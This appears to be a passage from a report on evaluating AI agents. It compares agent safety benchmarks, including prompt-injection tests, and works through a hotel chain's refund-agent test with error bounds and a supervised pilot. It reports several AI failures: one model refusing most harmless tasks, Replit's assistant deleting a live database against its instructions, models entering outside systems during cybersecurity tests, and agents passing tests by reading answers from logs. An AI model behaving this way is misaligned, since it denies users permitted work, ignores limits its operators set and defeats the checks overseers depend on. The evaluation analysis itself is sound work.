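Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in speed and price. Kimi K3 matched the score of one GPT-6 Astra configuration on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long. At its highest score, 91.6%, Astra cost $0.71 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score in about the same time for $0.11. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, however, Astra scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, and Gemini scored 59.9% at $2.91.

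A buyer also cannot work out an agent's speed from how much it reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues found that raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning effort increased its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time from 492 seconds to 268. At low effort the model wrote less text but kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It took 56 steps on average, versus about 33 at medium effort.

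### Whether safety tests fill the gap

Researchers have built separate tests of agent safety, and a buyer might use a score from one of them to cover what a success rate omits. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four of these tests are interchangeable when a developer compares models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tool calls. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that the user requests.

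They ran the tests' official software on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models had usable results on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had results on AgentDojo, too few to draw a conclusion. The table shows four of the 18. Higher numbers mean safer models. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless.

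| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. By the conversion used earlier for capability scores, two benchmarks would rank two random models' safety in the same order about 57% of the time, little better than chance. The correlations for the three pairs of widely completed benchmarks were 0.30, 0.02 and −0.33. Their median is 0.02, so the 0.22 must come from a different set of comparisons or models.

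Parallel analysis kept no components, so these scores show no counterpart to the general factor in capability scores. But 18 models are too few to rule one out, and Wang and colleagues say only that they do not infer a common safety factor. Their early results show that small samples can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off with seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

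The tests differ partly because they measure different behaviour, which does not make any of them invalid. Scores on AgentHarm did correlate with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts (0.72 after adjusting for knowledge). A developer worried about harmful requests could learn something from either test, but not much about hidden instructions.

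How closely a safety score reflects capability depends on the test and how it is scored. Wang and colleagues compared safety scores with results on two exams, MMLU and GPQA. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Its specificity, which measures only how well models recognise safe records, had a correlation of 0.16. Models with more knowledge were evidently better at spotting unsafe actions but not much better at recognising harmless ones.

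A weak agent can also appear safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. This may have raised the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the study. InjecAgent has a related problem, because only 116 of that model's 300 outputs were valid. The model's score of 0.32 excludes the invalid outputs. It would be 0.12 if they all counted as successful attacks, or 0.74 if they all counted as safe.

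A model can even get a respectable safety score without making any judgement. R-Judge's headline metric is an F1 score, calculated like Ask-F1 but from the records a model labels unsafe. If a share b of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

A model that labels every R-Judge record harmful would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Because 52.7% of the records are harmful, there are too few harmless ones for false alarms to lower the score much. The same kind of formula works better in *HiL Bench* because an agent can ask any number of irrelevant questions, and each one lowers its score.

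An agent can be overcautious in practice too. In the security part of Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions but refused 68% of the harmless tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini followed 0.4% of the instructions and refused 0.5% of the tasks. A test that counted only successful attacks would rank Haiku first, although most companies would prefer gpt-5.4-mini.

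The safety scores also did not help predict success at ordinary work. Exam knowledge correlated with success on τ²-bench's retail tasks at 0.60, but after adjusting for it, Wang and colleagues found no remaining link between any of the three safety tests and success. With about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so weaker links may exist.

The safety tests don't measure most of the six decisions, because they concentrate on attacks and harmful requests and so mainly test whether an agent refuses. Ana's request is harmless, and none of these tests would include a case like hers, where the user didn't specify the flight.

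### Why general and domain-specific tests both leave this out

Designers of general-capability tests lack a standard of harm because harm depends on the work. An agent can safely delete a file from a software project that keeps every earlier version, but not the only copy of a client's accounts. Cancelling Ana's ticket is free for 24 hours after she books it and may be expensive afterwards. Nobody can judge whether an agent should have asked for confirmation unless they know such rules, and a test meant to apply to every line of work cannot include them all. In the audit, GAIA received 1 point for tool execution and 0 for everything else.

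Designers of domain-specific tests have the rules, but they tend to grade the result rather than whether the agent followed them. They have good reason to, because a grader that required specific steps would fail agents that found a better route. Judging conduct usually requires a person or a language model to read the trajectory, as a language model did for the compliance and severity metrics in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. That costs more and introduces errors. As a result, a rule can appear in the agent's instructions without affecting its score.

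A grader that checks only results also gives full credit to agents that succeed by improper means, such as looking up answers in the logs described earlier. Improper means can cause damage outside the test too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes cases in which its models entered real outside systems while working on cybersecurity tests.

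Test-makers can check some conduct without grading every step. In Ana's case, a short program could search the trajectory to confirm that she agreed before the first cancellation, and flag any run in which the agent opened another passenger's reservation. Judging whether the agent should have asked about the morning flight is harder to automate, because someone who knows the airline's customers has to decide which details are worth asking about.

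## Combining general and domain tests to judge an agent for one job

Suppose a hotel chain receives 2,000 refund requests a month and wants an agent to handle them. The agent would read each guest's message, find the booking, apply the refund policy, and then issue the refund, refuse it, or pass the case to staff.

Before testing, the finance department lists the severe errors: paying the wrong person, overpaying by more than $200, and revealing one guest's details to another. It also decides that an agent can work with real guests only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it makes a severe error in at most 1% of cases. The theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends setting such limits in advance and not relaxing them after seeing the results.

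### Shortlisting with public scores

The chain starts with general scores because they are free to look up. Of the five agents it could buy, three use models that score within two points of each other on a general index. The fourth scores somewhat lower but is much cheaper, and the fifth scores far lower. The chain drops only the fifth, since a small lead on a general index hardly predicts which model is better in one domain.

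There is some evidence that general tests are good enough for judging an agent for one job. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, found that when ten models were ranked by how much work they produced, a test without any context gave much the same order as a domain test.

The public domain-specific tests closest to the job are the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, which include refunds under a written policy. On about 100 tasks, Alder, Birch and Cedar score 86%, 88% and 84%, and the cheap agent scores 66%. The standard error is about 3.5 points for each of the top three, so the chain treats them as tied and drops the cheap agent.

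The chain also reads the refund tasks that the agents failed, because the overall scores include exchanges and other work. If all three agents had often refunded the wrong amount, the chain would have stopped there or looked for an agent that only drafts replies. Even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent could handle the chain's own refunds, because they differ from those in the test.

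| In the public tasks | At the hotel chain | What the chain adds to its own test |
|---|---|---|
| One written policy covers every case | Hotels have different rates, and managers make exceptions | Cases that only a manager may decide |
| The company can refund the customer directly | A booking site often holds the money | Cases where the agent must send the guest to the site |
| Simulated customers mostly cooperate | Some guests are angry, and a few impersonate others | Pressure and failed identity checks |
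| Records are generally complete | Some bookings are missing or entered twice | Empty and contradictory records |

The chain then checks how common each difference is. If booking sites hold the money for 10% of requests, the public scores are still a reasonable basis for the shortlist. If the figure is 60%, the scores cover less than half the job, and the chain should reconsider the cheap agent.

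The test should include cases with incomplete records, even if such records are rare. *Read and Ignore* warns that an agent that behaves well in a scenario full of content may not behave well in a sparse one. Agents in that study often wrote what they were told to write without reading the records.

### Writing tasks from past requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* with seven companies that use agents in their main business. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.4 out of 100, while the same model in Codex averaged 53.5. Scores varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Newer models would probably do better, but an average across fields with such different scores is of little use to a company in one of them.

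Lu and colleagues describe four stages in making such a test: recruiting the company, finding out its requirements, turning them into tasks, and revising the tasks with its experts. At the hotel chain, the test makers might learn in the second stage that staff always refund one night if the air conditioning fails, although this isn't written down anywhere.

The chain draws 400 of last year's requests at random. It discards 100 that nobody can reconstruct and records what kinds of requests they were. For each of the other 300, two experienced employees independently decide the right outcome, and a manager settles disagreements. Where the evidence is ambiguous, the grader accepts more than one outcome, which Lonkar recommends over inventing a single right answer.

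The next step is to test the grader. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Ghosh (2026) advises builders to reuse existing tasks and software and put their effort into expert knowledge and checking. The guide's example adapts a public task in which an agent fits curves to the peaks in a physics laboratory's measurements of graphene. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the builders tried a script that only read the height of each peak. The script produced the expected final ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The builders added a check on the fitted curves.

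The chain can do the same with a script that refunds every booking in full. If 70% of past requests ended in a full refund, the script would score about 70%, and an agent that scored 75% would be only about five points better.

The guide also recommends reading the trajectories before interpreting a score. In its example, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 attempts, two because it fitted the curves wrongly and 11 because it produced no results file. Similarly, an agent that calculates the right refund but never calls the payment tool needs a different fix from one that misreads the policy.

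Suppose the three agents do as follows on one run of each request.

| Agent | Correct outcomes | Severe errors | 95% upper bound on severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 279 of 300 (93%) | 3 | 2.6% |
| Birch | 267 of 300 (89%) | 0 | 1.0% |
| Cedar | 246 of 300 (82%) | 1 | 1.6% |

Alder has the highest success rate, but only Birch meets the limit. Including severe errors in an overall average would not solve this. Lonkar proves that one system can have a higher average than another while being worse on the most important measure, whatever positive weights the average uses.

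These results do not prove that Birch is safer than Alder, because the difference between Alder's three errors and Birch's none could be chance. If all three errors came from a payment tool that can pay any card, engineers could restrict the tool to the card the guest used. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that limit agents in similar ways. It would then be worth testing Alder again on new requests, because its engineers have seen the old ones.

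### What 300 cases without a severe error show

Let p be the chance of a severe error on any request. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, U, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 requests, U is 0.99%. U is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

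A 1% bound is not very reassuring for this job, since a 1% error rate would mean 20 severe errors in 2,000 monthly requests. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the chain would need about 2,995 independent cases without a severe error.

Running 300 different requests once each provides much stronger evidence than running 60 requests five times each, though preparing only 60 may take less work. Suppose an agent always refunds the wrong card when two guests have split a bill, and 2% of requests involve a split bill. There is about a 30% chance that 60 randomly chosen requests include no split bills, in which case repeating them cannot reveal the fault. With 300 different requests, the chance of missing it is about 0.2%.

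Five runs of one request would be worth five new requests only if every request were equally likely to go wrong. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure how far this is from true with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of one task. From their formula for the variance of an average, n tasks with T runs each are worth about

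nT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

independent trials. The table applies this to 60 requests with five runs each and no severe errors. The two middle rows use the lowest and highest ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues report for GAIA.

| ICC | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (requests all alike) | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.304 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 0.774 | 73 | 4.0% |
| 1 (every run of a request agrees) | 60 | 4.9% |

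The GAIA figures are for correct answers, and the ICC for severe errors could be quite different. A test without any severe errors provides no data to estimate it, so the cautious choice is to count 60 trials. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler standard error that divides by the total number of runs, which would make the mistake described here. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model tests, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones when tests sample the same items repeatedly.

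Different requests can also be closely related. Forty requests from guests of one cancelled conference are closer to one test case than to 40, so the chain should sample requests from many hotels and months.

The bound also depends on how reliably the grader notices errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests that when a study reports no serious side effects from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the chain's grader catches only half of all severe errors, finding none in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 2% on their rate.

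### Repeating and changing the requests

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. The chain picks 60 of the 300 requests and runs Birch four more times on each to calculate pass^5. If Birch keeps failing the same kinds of request, staff can take those over. If its failures are scattered, the extra checking may take more time than the agent saves, and the chain should not buy it.

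The chain then changes the same 60 requests in four ways. It rewords the messages, renames fields in the booking records, removes some records, and makes the payment tool time out. The last change is the most dangerous for this job. If the tool refunds the guest but times out before confirming, an agent that retries will refund the guest twice. Telling the agent not to retry is a weak safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade it. A payment system that rejects a second refund for the same booking is much safer.

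Sixty requests per change are enough to find common faults but too few to show that severe errors are rare. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate networks, calculates that supporting a claim of less than 1% damage takes a few hundred runs in each condition. The chain could do that many runs for payment timeouts, where a mistake is expensive, and accept less certainty about renamed fields.

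### A supervised pilot

For two months, Birch proposes a refund or refusal for each real request, and an employee approves or corrects it before any money moves. The pilot covers situations the chain could not put into its test, such as guests who send the wrong documents or change their story. It also provides the large sample that the test lacked. If none of 4,000 proposals contains a severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate falls to about 0.075%, or one or two errors a month.

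That figure depends on employees reading what they approve. After a few hundred correct proposals, some may stop checking. Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they change something that was right. The chain can plant a few wrong proposals and see how many its employees catch.

If the pilot goes well, the chain can decide which refunds still need approval. Let q be the chance that a proposal is correct, L the loss from a wrong one, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that an error remains after review. Lonkar shows that review has the lower expected cost when

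q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a review costs $4 and leaves 1% of refunds wrong. If a mistake would cost $400, review is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than 98% likely to be right. If a mistake would cost $40, the threshold falls to 89%. An agent that gets 96% of ordinary refunds right could pay the small ones without review, while staff approve the large ones. The chain should estimate q from the pilot's results for each kind of request, because agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to which attempts failed. Privacy breaches have no agreed price, so the original limit on severe errors still applies to them.

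One severe error in the pilot would not necessarily end the project, but the chain would keep requiring human approval for that kind of request until it had fixed the cause and tested the repair. The chain would drop the agent, even without a severe error, if staff had to correct so many proposals that they saved no time.

### What organisations do in practice

Few organisations seem to test agents this thoroughly. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilots and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described agents at those stages. Lu and colleagues published a newer but smaller survey of 27 AI product companies in April 2026.

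| Practice | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A language model judges the output | 52% | The same 31 |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | The same 31 |
| No set of test tasks with expected outputs | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Low confidence that model updates improve the product | 63% | 27 companies |
| Developers do the testing as a side task | 70% | The same 27 |
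| No explicit criteria for success | 26% | The same 27 |

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The other five built their own test sets, one from scratch and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. By this count, none of the 20 used a public benchmark as its formal test.

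The 74% figure is less reliable than it looks. It represents 23 of 31 respondents, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. The paper's abstract describes these practitioners as relying "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so choosing human evaluation doesn't mean it was their main one.

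Some teams had good reasons for not building a test. Two spent months collecting and labelling data, and another customised its agent so much for each client that no standard test would fit. A team whose agent handled insurance learned about errors only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. But these reasons don't always justify going straight to live users. An A/B test is sensible for comparing two styles of reply, but if the chain used one for refunds, it would learn of severe errors only after they had affected guests.

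### Cost and upkeep

Most of the hotel chain's costs are for labour. If two employees each spend 20 minutes on every one of 300 requests, they need 200 hours in total. The tests above take 1,380 runs: 900 to compare three agents, 240 repeats and 240 with changes. Even at $1 per run, they would cost $1,380, probably less than a week of one specialist's time. Setting up the software also takes work. Rogge (2026) notes in *Evaluating agents on the Hub* that running a long agent benchmark usually requires a workstation, several paid accounts and a laptop that stays awake for a day, and describes how to run one on Hugging Face's machines instead.

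*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses results from ten public agent benchmarks to compare strategies for saving money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. A well-chosen subset may be enough to estimate a success rate, but it has too few cases to show that an error is rare. A small hotel with 50 refunds a month should probably have someone approve every refund instead of running the 300-case test.

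The chain should also rerun its test whenever the model, scaffold, tools or refund policy changes. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break an existing agent, so some teams keep old models running.

Suppose a new version of Birch gets 273 of the 300 requests right instead of 267. It has fixed 14 old failures but introduced eight new ones. McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose result changed, gives

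(|14 − 8| − 1)² / (14 + 8) = 1.14,

well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The update may be no better, and the eight new failures deserve a close look before the chain installs it.

Each time engineers use a failed request to improve the agent, that request becomes weaker evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. The chain can move such requests into a set for routine checks and add cases from recent months to a set that the engineers never see. It also has to update the expected outcomes when the policy changes. If a vendor's model processes the requests, the contract should forbid training on them, to protect guests and to keep the answers out of the next model.

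### Whether outsiders can check a private test

Ghosh objects that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on. If the chain tells Alder's vendor that its agent made three severe errors, the vendor cannot check whether the grader was wrong. Faulty answer keys are common even in public tests that many people have examined, so the vendor has reason to doubt the result. Another hotel chain also cannot compare its agent's 90% with Birch's 89%, because the two tests use different requests.

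One reply is that the chain does not need a score it can compare with results from elsewhere, because it is choosing among three agents for its own refunds and ran all three on the same requests. Publishing the requests would also expose guests' details and let future models learn the answers.

Public scores are not always well checked. According to PyTorchKR, the Hugging Face guide cites a finding that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. Private testing is common among professional evaluators. Artificial Analysis, for example, bases 60% of the latest version of its Intelligence Index on private test sets or tests with withheld answers.

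As a compromise, the guide proposes that test-makers keep the questions private but publish the evaluation software, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. The chain could do this and also publish a few invented requests as examples. It could show each vendor the trajectories in which its agent made severe errors, with guests' details removed, and let the vendor dispute them. An outside auditor could inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement.

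A technical solution may become available for cases where neither side wants to reveal its material. Google DeepMind has piloted a "double-blind" evaluation in a secure computing environment that hides the test questions from the model's developer and the model's parameters from the tester. Someone independent would still have to review the questions, because this setup does not show that they are good.

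The objection is weak when the chain uses the score only to choose an agent, because the chain suffers much of the harm from a bad test. It is much stronger if the vendor advertises the score or the chain offers it to a regulator as proof of safety. The people relying on the score would then have no way to find errors in it, and the company presenting it would have little reason to look for them.
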